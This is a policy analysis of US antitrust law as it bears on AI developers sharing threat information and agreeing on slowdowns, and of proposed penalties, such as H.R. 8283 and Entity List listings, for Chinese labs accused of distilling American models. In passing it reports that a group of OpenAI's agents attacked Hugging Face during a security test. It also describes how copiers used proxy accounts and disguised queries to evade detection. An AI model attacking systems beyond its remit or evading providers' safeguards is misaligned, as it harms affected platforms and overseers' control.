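In April 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC addressed the same fear about ordinary cybersecurity. They acknowledged that some companies hesitated to share threat information because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust law, but said antitrust should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". They reasoned that this information is usually technical, such as the signature of malicious software, and very different from prices or business plans.

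That reasoning fits much of the information AI developers want to exchange. But *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), from the national security think tank FDD, notes that the statement made an exception for information that might reveal business details or affect prices. Evidence of covert distillation can include a lot of user data, from which a rival might learn who a developer's large customers are and how much they buy.

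Congress went further in December 2015 with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. The version the Senate passed provided that exchanging threat indicators for cybersecurity purposes "shall not be considered a violation of any provision of antitrust laws". It also protected companies that help each other investigate or stop a threat. Because this protection is in a statute, companies can invoke it against private plaintiffs as well as the agencies.

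Schnabel and Crane treat the law as evidence that the 2014 statement was not enough. But the law also addressed other concerns, including privacy lawsuits and the public release of information that companies give the government, so Congress had reasons to pass it even if the statement had resolved the antitrust problem. They also concede that the law may not have significantly changed what antitrust law allowed, and they see its main benefit as certainty.

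It is doubtful whether the 2015 law covers covert distillation. Its definition of a threat excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service, and American developers have mostly described distillation as a breach of their terms. They could argue that using false identities goes beyond such a breach, or that a business customer's contract is not a consumer agreement. The law also does not permit exchanging customer lists, which could hinder developers who want to compare accounts.

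CNAS's *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026) says that the law may protect some sharing about AI threats but that companies cannot be sure what it covers. The Department of Homeland Security updated its guidance on the law in November 2025 without mentioning AI. CNAS wants Congress to amend the law to cover signs of distillation, such as unusual patterns of questions.

### Did the 2015 law increase sharing?

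CNAS writes that the law "demonstrably strengthened" American cyber defenses and encouraged the growth of industry groups that exchange threat information. CNAS's evidence is mostly testimony from the law's supporters. In March 2025, a coalition that included banks, electric utilities and technology companies told Congress that the law had improved their response to large attacks. A congressional staffer estimated that letting it expire would reduce the flow of threat information by 80 to 90 percent.

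These people know the subject, but the companies benefit from the legal protection, and the staffer's figure is a forecast. Neither source compares sharing before and after 2015.

CNAS also cites the ILOVEYOU virus of May 2000. A financial industry group for sharing threat information learned of the virus hours before the government did but did not alert the relevant agencies directly. CNAS uses the example to show the harm legal fears can cause, but the example also shows that banks had a way to share threat information with each other 15 years before Congress gave them an antitrust exemption.

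Better figures exist for a federal program, supported by the law, through which companies and agencies automatically exchange threat indicators. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of indicators shared through the program fell by 93 percent between 2020 and 2022, largely because one major federal contributor stopped sending them. These figures are weak evidence about private exchanges between competitors, but because the legal protection was in force the whole time, they show that sharing can fall sharply for reasons other than legal risk.

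The law has become less dependable since then. It expired in September 2025, and companies went more than six weeks without its protection before Congress restored it through 30 January 2026. After another short lapse, an extension signed on 3 February kept it in force through September 2026. The antitrust clause protects exchanges after that only if Congress has extended the law again. CNAS reports that Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked a long-term renewal and tried to remove the law's protection against lawsuits.

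The six-week lapse was a chance to test the staffer's estimate, but CNAS gives no figures for how far sharing fell. A sharp drop would be good evidence that companies depend on statutory protection.

### What the Frontier Model Forum's members share

The Frontier Model Forum's members signed their information-sharing agreement in March 2025. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it had spent the previous year working out the agreement's scope with the members' experts and lawyers. A year is a long time when the threats are urgent, but the lawyers did approve an agreement without an antitrust exemption, and after the agencies had withdrawn their guidelines.

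The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members have shared security vulnerabilities, safety protocols and collections of "jailbreaks" (ways of getting past a model's safeguards). Their agreement also allows them to share information about possible attackers. The Forum has procedures meant to keep these exchanges within antitrust law.

In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the Forum to counter covert distillation. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that they were sharing information to detect it. These close competitors were therefore already doing some of what the Collaboration Act is meant to protect more than three months before its sponsors introduced it.

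How much they share is unclear. Felstead noted in 2025 that the Forum had published very few details of how its exchanges work. The case for an exemption is much weaker if the three companies give each other the accounts and network addresses behind a campaign than if they only describe general patterns.

Chris Meserole's testimony to a House subcommittee on 4 June gives some indication of whether current law allows the sharing. He described the members' caution, including their silence on how to counter distillation. Asked later in the hearing whether antitrust law needed reform, he said there was "a lack of clarity about what actually can be done". *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) provides a transcript.

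His account is consistent with the April report, since members could cautiously share information to detect copying without discussing a joint response. The line they drew also roughly follows the case law, since competitors who go from exchanging information about a threat to planning a response together may end up agreeing on whom to serve.

Even so, avoiding all discussion of countermeasures seems more cautious than the law requires. Some countermeasures are purely technical, such as changing a model's answers so that a copier learns less from them. Explaining one to a rival is much like explaining how to fix a security flaw, and members already share information about flaws. Guidance that distinguished technical countermeasures from other kinds could be useful even if it did not bind private plaintiffs.

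*Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) asks for "clear guidance" on what companies may share under existing law and says it would be especially valuable for distillation. Meserole did not ask for an exemption, but this does not mean he opposes one, because the Forum has a policy against lobbying. In 2024, Anthropic similarly told a federal agency that regulators should explain what safety coordination current antitrust law permits.

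Guidance would probably be enough for most companies to exchange technical information. The legal risk is already fairly low, and the largest developers have started sharing without guidance. An exemption would help more when companies want to act together against particular customers, because those customers are the most likely to sue.

### Other reasons companies keep quiet

Schnabel and Crane call antitrust fear "a central factor" in the lack of collaboration, but much of their evidence comes from people inside the companies, including employees speaking off the record. Employees can report what their lawyers told them, but they may not know whether executives would have approved the exchange without the antitrust concern. Antitrust law is also a convenient explanation for a company that doesn't want to say it would rather not help a rival.

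Developers may stay silent because they compete with each other. A developer that explains how it caught a copier uses its own engineers' time to protect a competitor's product. It can get some of the benefits of cooperation by acting alone, with little antitrust risk. Sandra Joyce, who leads Google's threat intelligence group, told the June hearing that in January Google had taken down IPIDEA, a network that hid where internet traffic came from. She said the takedown disrupted more than 500 threat actors and that people had used the network for malicious distillation, among other things.

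Trade secrets are another obstacle. A detailed report on how a developer detected copying may reveal what it monitors, how its model works and how many customers it has. Toner warned senators that developers must not use intellectual property concerns as an excuse to withhold information that could help governments and the public understand risks. She was referring to disclosure outside the industry, but a developer could use the same excuse with a rival. Confidentiality terms like the Forum's can reduce the risk to trade secrets without any change in antitrust law.

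Customer privacy may be a harder problem. People put medical questions, business plans and unpublished code into their prompts, and a developer that sends these to a rival may break its own promises or a privacy law. Developers can reduce the risk by sharing account details and scrambled prompts instead of readable text. The 2015 law let companies share threat indicators despite other laws, but required them to remove personal information unrelated to the threat. The Collaboration Act provides only an antitrust exemption, so developers would still have to follow privacy laws and their contracts with customers.

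A government-run center could set common rules for handling this data. In July 2025, the Trump administration proposed a center led by the Department of Homeland Security where AI companies could share information about threats with each other and the government. In February 2026, a senior official at the department's cybersecurity agency said there was no timeline for setting it up, according to FDD.

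Export controls are a separate legal worry, so Meserole asked for guidance on them as well. Under BIS rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export even within the United States, and AI companies employ many foreign engineers. The sudden controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 gave developers more reason to worry about which technical details they may share. An antitrust exemption would not protect developers who violated export controls by sharing those details.

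## Whether rivals should be free to agree on delays

The most disputed part of the Collaboration Act is its protection for agreements to delay or limit AI. In September and October 2026, Trump administration officials, Republican senators and critics of the large AI companies attacked the idea of letting developers slow down together.

### How a delay resembles a cartel

A cartel can raise prices by limiting how much its members sell. If oil producers agree to pump less, buyers compete for less oil and pay more, even if the producers never discuss a price. Courts therefore treat agreed limits on output much like price-fixing. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) cites a 1984 case about televised college football, in which the Supreme Court wrote that it ordinarily condemns such limits as illegal per se.

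An agreement to hold back a new AI model could hurt customers in a similar way. Suppose customers spend $1 billion a month on several developers' current models, and the release of a better model would cut their prices by 40 percent. If the developers all wait two months before releasing anything better, customers pay $800 million more for the same service and also go without the new model.

The Supreme Court did not apply the per se rule to the NCAA's limits on televised college football, because teams cannot offer a league without agreeing on some things, but it still struck down the limits. AI developers would struggle to argue that they also need to agree, since each can build and sell a model without the others.

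The legal risk depends on how developers arrange a pause. Felstead discusses a proposal by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, under which a developer stops work on any model that fails a test for dangerous abilities. Other developers then stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. If each developer decides for itself whether to stop, the risk is low because they have no agreement. If they sign a contract with each other, a court might find it illegal per se. Instead, each could sign a contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, but one developer's failed test would still halt another's work.

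For a pause to be effective, developers would have to commit to stopping, tell each other about failed tests, let someone check compliance, and agree on what happens to a developer that cheats. A plaintiff could use all of this as evidence, which would make the agreement easy to prove in court.

### National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States

Developers who agreed to a delay would want to argue in court that it protected the public. The leading case on that defense is the 1978 decision about engineers who refused to compete on price.

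The National Society of Professional Engineers had about 69,000 members, including some 12,000 consulting engineers who worked on buildings, bridges and similar projects. Its code of ethics banned competitive bidding. A client was supposed to choose an engineer by reputation and only then discuss the fee. If they couldn't agree, the client could try another engineer. If the client insisted on comparing prices first, the engineers had to withdraw.

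The Justice Department sued in 1972. The society admitted that it had the rule but argued that price competition would tempt engineers to cut corners and design unsafe or wasteful structures. The trial judge ruled against the society without deciding whether this was true, and the Supreme Court held that he did not need to. All eight justices who took part found a violation.

Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for the Court that the Sherman Act reflects Congress's judgment that competition produces lower prices and better goods and services. Under the rule of reason, judges may consider how an agreement affects competition, but not whether competition is good. The Court called the society's argument "a frontal assault" on the basic policy of the Act. It also refused to make an exception for dangerous products, because so many products are potentially dangerous that the exception would effectively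 repeal the law.

The judgment went beyond the bidding rule and barred the society from stating in its official policies that competitive bidding was unethical, though individual engineers could still refuse to bid.

AI developers who agreed on a delay would make a similar argument, that competition pushes them to release models before they are safe. Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient with a monitored pause, because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people outside any transaction. But people who drive over a badly designed bridge are also outside the contract between the engineer and the client, so the two cases differ mainly in scale.

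The Court did accept that professional rules can promote competition. Developers might therefore be able to defend a common safety test for new models, since buyers benefit from knowing that a product meets a standard and developers could still race to pass the test. They would find it much harder to defend an agreement to release nothing before a set date.

The Court also wrote that arguments about an industry's special characteristics should be made to Congress, which can grant an exemption. Supporters of the Collaboration Act are doing that. The case is good evidence that developers need an exemption to agree on delays, but it is not a reason to refuse them one.

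### What the developers have asked for

Anthropic has changed its request several times. In June 2026, in an essay that Felstead quotes, its policy institute wrote that the company expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In September, Amodei (2026) made a milder request in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted developers to take enough time to make each model safe, with outside evaluators to confirm it, but not to stop training models. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to "unchecked AI progress". He acknowledged that some of this was "legally challenging" and would need government support.

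*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei thought certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days after his essay, Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, responded favorably to Amodei's proposal, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). Google has endorsed the Collaboration Act but did not mention delays.

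AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a "broad exemption", according to Law360. That sounds much broader than the waiver Amodei described. Some companies may have wanted more than Anthropic did, or they may have asked for more in private than in public.

AI users have sued Anthropic and three other developers over an alleged slowdown, seeking treble damages and an injunction. Their complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic*, filed on 18 September, relies on executives' public statements and press reports, with no leaked documents or confidential witnesses. It alleges an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk.

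Stan notes that the complaint does not accuse the companies of faking their safety concerns. After *Professional Engineers*, the plaintiffs may not need to make that accusation. Their bigger problem is proving an agreement. Executives can praise an essay, and their companies can work together on safety, without promising each other to slow down. The Collaboration Act would have protected such a promise only if the companies had notified the Justice Department first.

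### Why a developer might not want to pause alone

A developer can legally pause on its own, but it could quickly fall behind. According to Felstead, METR, a group that tests AI models, found that the length of the software tasks models can complete doubles about every four months. If two developers are level and one stops for four months, its rival's models could handle tasks twice as long as its own by the time it resumes. Anthropic warned in its June essay that a lone pause would mainly change which company was in front. If the least cautious developers caught up, the pause could make everyone less safe.

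The pressure to release also affects models that nobody wants to stop. Just Security argues that developers have less time to build safeguards and evaluate risks when they fear falling behind competitors.

Felstead points to a 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. This is weak evidence about antitrust law, because few developers wanted to pause anyway. Amodei writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

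Amodei now has two reasons for wanting more time. AI has begun to speed up the development of its successors, and in 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a security test. He believes that an extra year or two of safety research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong. The benefit of an agreed delay depends heavily on how much researchers would achieve in that time, and others might reasonably disagree with him about that.

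Supporters also argue that the Collaboration Act protects enough against abuse, since companies must notify the government of a delay and prove their good faith if sued, and they could face an injunction. These conditions should deter companies from using safety as a pretext for fixing prices. They are less useful against a sincere agreement that lasts longer than necessary, because no one has to show that the extra safety outweighs the harm to customers.

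### The opposition in September and October 2026

Two Republican senators opposed an antitrust exemption within days of Amodei's essay. *Smackdown for AI companies seeking 'antitrust exemption'* (Mark, 2026) reproduces Politico's account of a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing on 15 September. Ted Cruz of Texas accused AI executives of using talk of catastrophe to "lock in our monopoly status", and said that if they were about to destroy the world, they should stop. Josh Hawley of Missouri said "absolutely not" to exempting three or four of the most powerful companies in history so that they could "collude together". Their opposition is a serious obstacle to the Collaboration Act, because the Senate sent the bill to that committee.

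Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that request more safety regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits among themselves. The two requests are not necessarily inconsistent, since a company could prefer a law that binds everyone and want agreements with rivals until Congress passes one. But Ferguson has reason to be suspicious, because the companies, rather than the government, would write the agreements.

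In October the administration called the request "moat-digging", business slang for protecting a company from new competitors. By itself, a delay among the leading developers would help such competitors, because smaller companies outside the agreement could use the time to catch up. The criticism is more convincing if the leaders also restrict access to their models or persuade the government to impose their standards on everyone else.

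The leading developers could also profit without keeping anyone out. They spend heavily on new models because they fear each other, so an agreed slowdown would let them all spend less while customers kept paying for the current models. Anthropic may have more to gain than most. Karpf argues that the company is winning the race and points out that it was preparing to go public. He accepts that the race is dangerous but does not want the companies to police themselves.

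An antitrust case against American carmakers is a discouraging precedent for letting rivals agree on delays. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the four largest carmakers and their trade association of conspiring since 1953 to delay pollution controls. The companies had presented their cooperation as a joint effort to fight smog, and they settled without admitting wrongdoing. The comparison is imperfect because the carmakers allegedly delayed equipment that would have protected the public, while AI developers propose to delay a product that might harm it. But the case shows that a public-spirited reason for working together can also serve companies that would rather not compete.

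Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. They want to allow AI safety talks under an interim structure "until real leadership arrives in Washington". They differ from Cruz because they see a use for the talks but object to the exemption.

### Antitrust exemptions and liability exemptions

An antitrust exemption protects companies from claims that they restricted competition, while a liability exemption usually means protection from claims that a company's product hurt someone. People can easily confuse the two, especially when reports describe the companies' request as an exemption from "antitrust liability".

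If Hugging Face sued OpenAI over the attack by OpenAI's agents, the Collaboration Act would not give OpenAI a defense. Nor would a liability exemption help the four companies in the *Buist* case. Critics who fear that developers will escape responsibility for dangerous models are therefore worried about the liability exemption, although a company could seek both protections.

### Where antitrust specialists divide

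The seven antitrust experts whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce quoted in November 2026 mostly opposed an exemption for agreed slowdowns but disagreed about what current law allows.

One expert thought ordinary rule of reason analysis could handle legitimate cooperation. Another objected that this would have agencies and courts weigh harm to competition against safety, which *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids. This expert also feared that if safety were accepted as a justification, many other social goals could be too.

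The second expert's reading of the case seems better. If so, agency guidance would help much less with agreed delays than with sharing threat information. The agencies could promise not to sue over a delay that met certain conditions, but states and private plaintiffs could still sue, relying on the Supreme Court's decision.

That expert still preferred guidance to an exemption, because technology might make a statute obsolete and agencies can amend or withdraw guidance more easily. Opponents of the chip bills make the same argument for leaving export limits to BIS. As with export limits, the drawback is that the next administration may withdraw the guidance, so companies can't rely on it. The antitrust agencies withdrew their collaboration guidelines in 2024.

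Two other experts suggested alternatives. One wanted the government to regulate the development of leading models in advance, because major developers had shown they lacked the incentive to avoid the risks themselves. The other thought a standard-setting organization might be able to improve safety within current law.

One of the experts warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". In a case the Supreme Court decided in 1988, makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of an influential safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against approving plastic conduit. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. The Court let a jury verdict against one of the steel companies stand. An AI standards body would need voting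 rules that stopped the largest developers from recruiting voters in a similar way.

Only one of the seven experts was clearly open to an exemption, and that expert treated guidance as an acceptable alternative. But the Chamber's question did not describe the Collaboration Act's safeguards, so the experts were not judging the bill itself.

### Narrower designs

Congress could exempt only the sharing of threat information. This would be easy to draft, because the June amendment published by the House Rules Committee put sharing and delays in separate clauses. An exemption for sharing would cover most of what the sponsors say they want. According to Capitol Releases, they describe the bill as a "narrowly tailored" safe harbor for sharing threat information and coordinating "defensive measures". The narrower exemption would also answer many of the opponents' complaints, which are mostly about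 slowdowns. But it would not help companies that want to hold back a dangerous model together, and developers who shared information about a threat might still be afraid to agree on how to respond.

The government could also bring the companies together. The Trump administration did so on 29 September, when six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord shows that the government can get rivals to agree on safety practices without an antitrust exemption, but its terms do not include a slowdown.

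Government encouragement is not a defense if companies go beyond talking and agree on a delay. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that had jointly bought surplus gasoline to support prices, and it held that informal approval from federal officials would not have protected them. Government-convened talks would therefore need legal backing before companies could safely use them to agree on a delay.

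The Defense Production Act of 1950 can provide such backing in some cases. It lets the government bring competitors together to make voluntary agreements for national defense, with officials present at the meetings. The Attorney General must find that a less anticompetitive agreement would not work, and participants who follow the rules get a defense against antitrust suits. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. It could probably use the Act for some joint work on AI security, but an administration that considers faster AI development vital to defense is unlikely to use it for a slowdown.

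Congress could also require approval, not just notice, before a delay begins. It could follow a 2006 pandemic preparedness law that lets makers of vaccines and other medical products seek an antitrust exemption for a written agreement. The Attorney General normally has 15 business days to decide, and an exemption lasts up to three years.

Approval would make an official answerable for each agreement and give that official a chance to shorten it or remove unnecessary terms. Three weeks could be too long to wait if developers had just discovered a dangerous ability in models they were about to release. Congress could let developers agree to a short delay while the Attorney General considered the request.

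As with chip licenses, the choice between notice and approval decides what happens if officials do nothing. Under the U.S. Senate bill, the companies could go ahead unless the Attorney General persuaded a court to stop them, whereas under an approval requirement they would have to wait. The current administration would probably reject most slowdowns, so an exemption that required approval would be of little use to the companies before 2029, which opponents would see as an advantage.

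A sunset clause would end the exemption on a set date unless Congress renewed it. The 2006 law's antitrust provision was due to expire after six years, and Congress later extended it. A sunset makes sense for AI because nobody knows how often developers would use the exemption or whether they would abuse it. But lawmakers would learn little from the trial period if the notices stayed secret, so Congress would need at least a regular summary of them. Congress should also protect agreements made before the deadline, or developers might stop cooperating months early. The repeated lapses of the 2015 cybersecurity law make this a realistic concern.

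Congress could avoid the antitrust problem by setting the limits itself, because a developer that stops when a statute requires it is not conspiring with its competitors. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. Amodei (2026) moved toward it in November, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside evaluators and "speed limits" on AI that improves itself. Unlike an antitrust exemption, a statutory limit would also apply to a developer that refused to join a voluntary agreement.

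## Penalties proposed for foreign labs that copy US models

In February 2026, three American developers reported that outsiders were copying their models on a large scale. Anthropic said that three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy its Claude models. MiniMax generated more than 13 million of the 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*. Anthropic attributed about 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

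These counts don't measure how much each lab gained. MiniMax and Moonshot mostly collected examples of Claude writing code and using software tools. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers. A lab can use such grades as a reward signal when training its own model, so DeepSeek may have gained more from each exchange.

The labs allegedly gained access through commercial proxy services, which resell accounts and hide who is using them. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated requests to make it harder to spot. When Anthropic closed accounts, others replaced them within hours.

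OpenAI wrote to the House select committee on China about "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models" (quoted in Defense One, 2026). It said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically and had disguised their access by going through third parties. Google reported that distillation attacks had increased over the previous year. It described one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at the reasoning of its Gemini models, but did not publicly blame a particular lab.

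All three companies compete with Chinese labs, and outsiders cannot check their account records. But Anthropic and OpenAI described similar methods, and the US government has since said that its own information supports the companies' claims.

The most specific government accusation came in July, when White House science adviser Michael Kratsios posted on X that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, an open-weight model released days earlier. He said the lab had a "sophisticated internal platform" for copying American models and switched between methods of access to avoid detection, according to *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (Stan, 2026). The day before Kratsios's post, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had threatened sanctions and said the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones.

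### Replies from Beijing and the labs

Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment on Kratsios's post. DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the charge in its replies to reviewers of its R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025. It said that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, though the web pages used to train its base model may have contained AI-generated text. Those replies do not cover the campaigns that Anthropic and OpenAI reported five months after the paper was published.

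China's Commerce Ministry gave a much broader reply on 27 July, according to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026). The ministry called the accusations unfounded and the American approach "AI hegemony", and it threatened to take "all necessary measures" in response to sanctions. It also said that Chinese models had come out at around the same time as leading American ones and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

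The point about timing is weak, because a lab can copy an older American model while developing its own new one. The comparison with American companies is stronger, since distillation is common everywhere. But Chinese developers publish many of their models for anyone to download and alter, whereas the American complaint is about disguised access to closed models.

### The April 2026 memo

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy set out the administration's position in a memo to the heads of federal agencies on 23 April 2026. Kratsios, who runs the office, wrote that foreign entities "principally based in China" were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to extract the abilities of American models. Asia Times reports that he conceded the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". He was more worried that labs could sell products that look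 comparable on selected tests at a fraction of the cost, and could deliberately remove safeguards.

In the memo, the government promises to give American companies information about the copying, help them coordinate, and develop best practices with them. On penalties, it promises only to "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. The memo doesn't name any labs or say which legal powers the government would use. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* urges the White House to name those powers publicly. That seems reasonable if the aim is deterrence, because labs can't weigh a penalty without knowing what it is.

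The administration did name labs through diplomatic channels. On 24 April the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message. A presidential memo in June was also mainly defensive. It told the Defense Secretary and the director of the National Security Agency to help companies protect their models from theft and copying (Government Executive, 2026).

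### What H.R. 8283 would punish

The main bill on penalties is H.R. 8283, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). Bill Huizenga, who also sponsored the Chip Security Act, introduced it on 15 April with John Moolenaar, a fellow Michigan Republican who chairs the select committee on China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 43–0 a week later, according to The Lobby (2026). The terms below come from the bill as introduced, and the committee may have changed some of them.

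The bill targets "model extraction attacks". An attack means querying a closed American model without authorization in order to build or improve another AI model, in at least one of these ways:

- getting around access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions
- using fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorized credentials
- breaking terms of service that forbid training on the model's outputs

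The bill sets no minimum number of queries. Officials could infer a lab's purpose from the volume and pattern of its queries, from coordinated accounts, or from queries that coincide with the development of another model.

Companies would partly define the offense themselves, because a breach of their terms would be enough. Suppose a graduate student in Germany opens an account under their own name, pays for 5,000 answers and trains a small model on them, although the provider's terms forbid it. That fits the bill's definition of an attack. Unlike an American student who did the same thing, the student would also count as an "entity of concern", because the term includes any foreign person who carries out an attack, from any country. The government would be very unlikely to sanction the student, but the bill leaves that decision to officials.

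H.R. 8283 also covers the proxy services, which it calls "fraudulent account network providers". The term applies only to foreign services that knowingly provide accounts that let entities of concern evade a developer's location restrictions. A service would not qualify solely for helping people in countries such as China reach the internet for free expression.

### The 180-day assessment

The State Department, working with the other agencies that settle export licensing disputes, would have 180 days after the bill became law to determine which entities had carried out attacks or run account networks. The agencies would also have to report whether foreign governments had helped, how the attackers worked and how reliable the detection methods were. Congress would get the findings within 210 days of the bill becoming law, then annual updates for three years.

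The bill does not state how strong the evidence must be. Much of it would come from American developers, who could choose whether to take part. The State Department would publish the attackers' names on a website for up to five years, but could not reveal a developer's confidential information without permission. This restriction protects detection methods that copiers could otherwise learn to evade, but it also means a lab might never see the evidence against it. The bill provides no hearing or appeal.

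The public "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" would not freeze a lab's money or stop its purchases, though it might worry banks and customers. The assessment may be more valuable than the list. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* points out that the public debate has relied on disclosures by the companies whose models the labs copied, and that the record does not show how central distillation is to any particular lab. A government finding for each lab would help Congress judge which penalties would do more good than harm.

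The bill's timing could exclude the best-known cases. The list covers attacks "in the past year", and by June 2027 the campaigns that Anthropic reported in February 2026 would be at least 16 months old. The bill also requires a vote by 30 July on adding attackers to the Entity List, but a literal reading would limit the vote to attacks that officials identify after they finish the assessment. That could leave as little as 30 days of activity to vote on. The agencies could still act against earlier attackers under existing powers, and the committee may have fixed the problem in its amendments.

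Supporters hoped to attach H.R. 8283 to the defense bill. Early summaries of the 8 December text list the three chip measures but not H.R. 8283.

### The Entity List

Officials from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State, and sometimes the Treasury, decide by majority vote whom to add to the Entity List. They need "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that a company has acted against US security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. The standard is low, and in November 2026 BIS listed Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia because of the risk that they would divert chips, without stating that they had done so (Bot Mutiny, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*, 2026).

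A listed lab would probably need a license for everything the export regulations cover, with a presumption of denial. That presumption would override the more lenient case-by-case review that Chinese companies can now get for the H200. A lab can request removal from the list in writing, but the same agencies decide, and their decision must be unanimous. A lawsuit would be difficult because export controls are exempt from most of the usual legal challenges.

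The agencies approved an Entity List listing for DeepSeek in 2025, before the main disclosures about distillation, according to Malay Mail's *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026), a Reuters story from June. The Commerce Department had not published the listing by then. More than 100 other companies were also waiting, as the administration tried to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. People familiar with the matter said Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, had sought since late 2025 to avoid listing Chinese parties.

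H.R. 8283 sets a deadline for the agencies to vote, but not for the Commerce Department to publish each listing. DeepSeek remained off the list even after the agencies voted against it. Congress could close this gap by adding a deadline for publication.

The government does not appear to have designated any lab for distillation as of 9 December 2026. In *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, Zhou (2026) found no such Entity List designation by mid-October, and the November listings were about chips. Z.AI (Zhipu) has been on the list since January 2025, but BIS added it for helping to modernize China's military.

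### Blocking assets

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president freeze foreign property and forbid transactions with its owners. H.R. 8283 would authorize the President to use it against labs and proxy services that officials identify as attackers. The President could block all their property in the United States or held by Americans, with exceptions for food, medicine, humanitarian aid and intelligence work. An American who willfully dealt with a blocked lab could face up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

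Blocking would do much more damage than an Entity List designation. American companies could not host the lab's software, pay it or invest in it, and American banks could not process its dollar payments. Under the Treasury Department's usual practice, the ban would also cover any company at least half owned by blocked parties. The Entity List has been less effective at restricting subsidiaries. Just Security cites research finding that listed Chinese technology companies have set up new, unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks.

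H.R. 8283 would add little to the President's powers. A president can already declare a national emergency and block property by executive order, and the bill would not remove the need for a declaration. It would mainly provide findings to support an order and signal that Congress wanted one. Under the bill, the President "may" block assets, so he would not have to act.

A blocked lab can petition the government for removal and sue in federal court. Judges usually defer to the executive on national security, and the government can show them classified evidence that the lab never sees. But such lawsuits can succeed. In 2021 the phone maker Xiaomi persuaded a judge to suspend investment restrictions imposed after the Pentagon listed it as a military company, and the Pentagon then removed it from the list.

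A Just Security article recommends increasing the pressure in stages. The government would first put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List. It would then issue an executive order with narrower sanctions, such as stopping American cloud companies from renting training compute to listed labs, and freezing the assets of executives and proxy operators. It would block the labs completely only if they continued copying US models. Each step would come with conditions for reversing it, to give the labs a reason to stop copying. The article's author works at the Law Reform Institute, which also advised the sponsors of the Collaboration Act.

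### Bans on government purchases

Other proposals would bar Chinese models from government work. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Nick LaLota, a New York Republican, introduced the China FIREWALL Act on 1 October 2026. It would forbid federal agencies to use models from "foreign entities of concern" and, as Zhou explains, would also cover software that American companies build on those models. The Senate's version of the defense bill would keep the Pentagon from using models associated with ten Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba, as well as models substantially derived from them.

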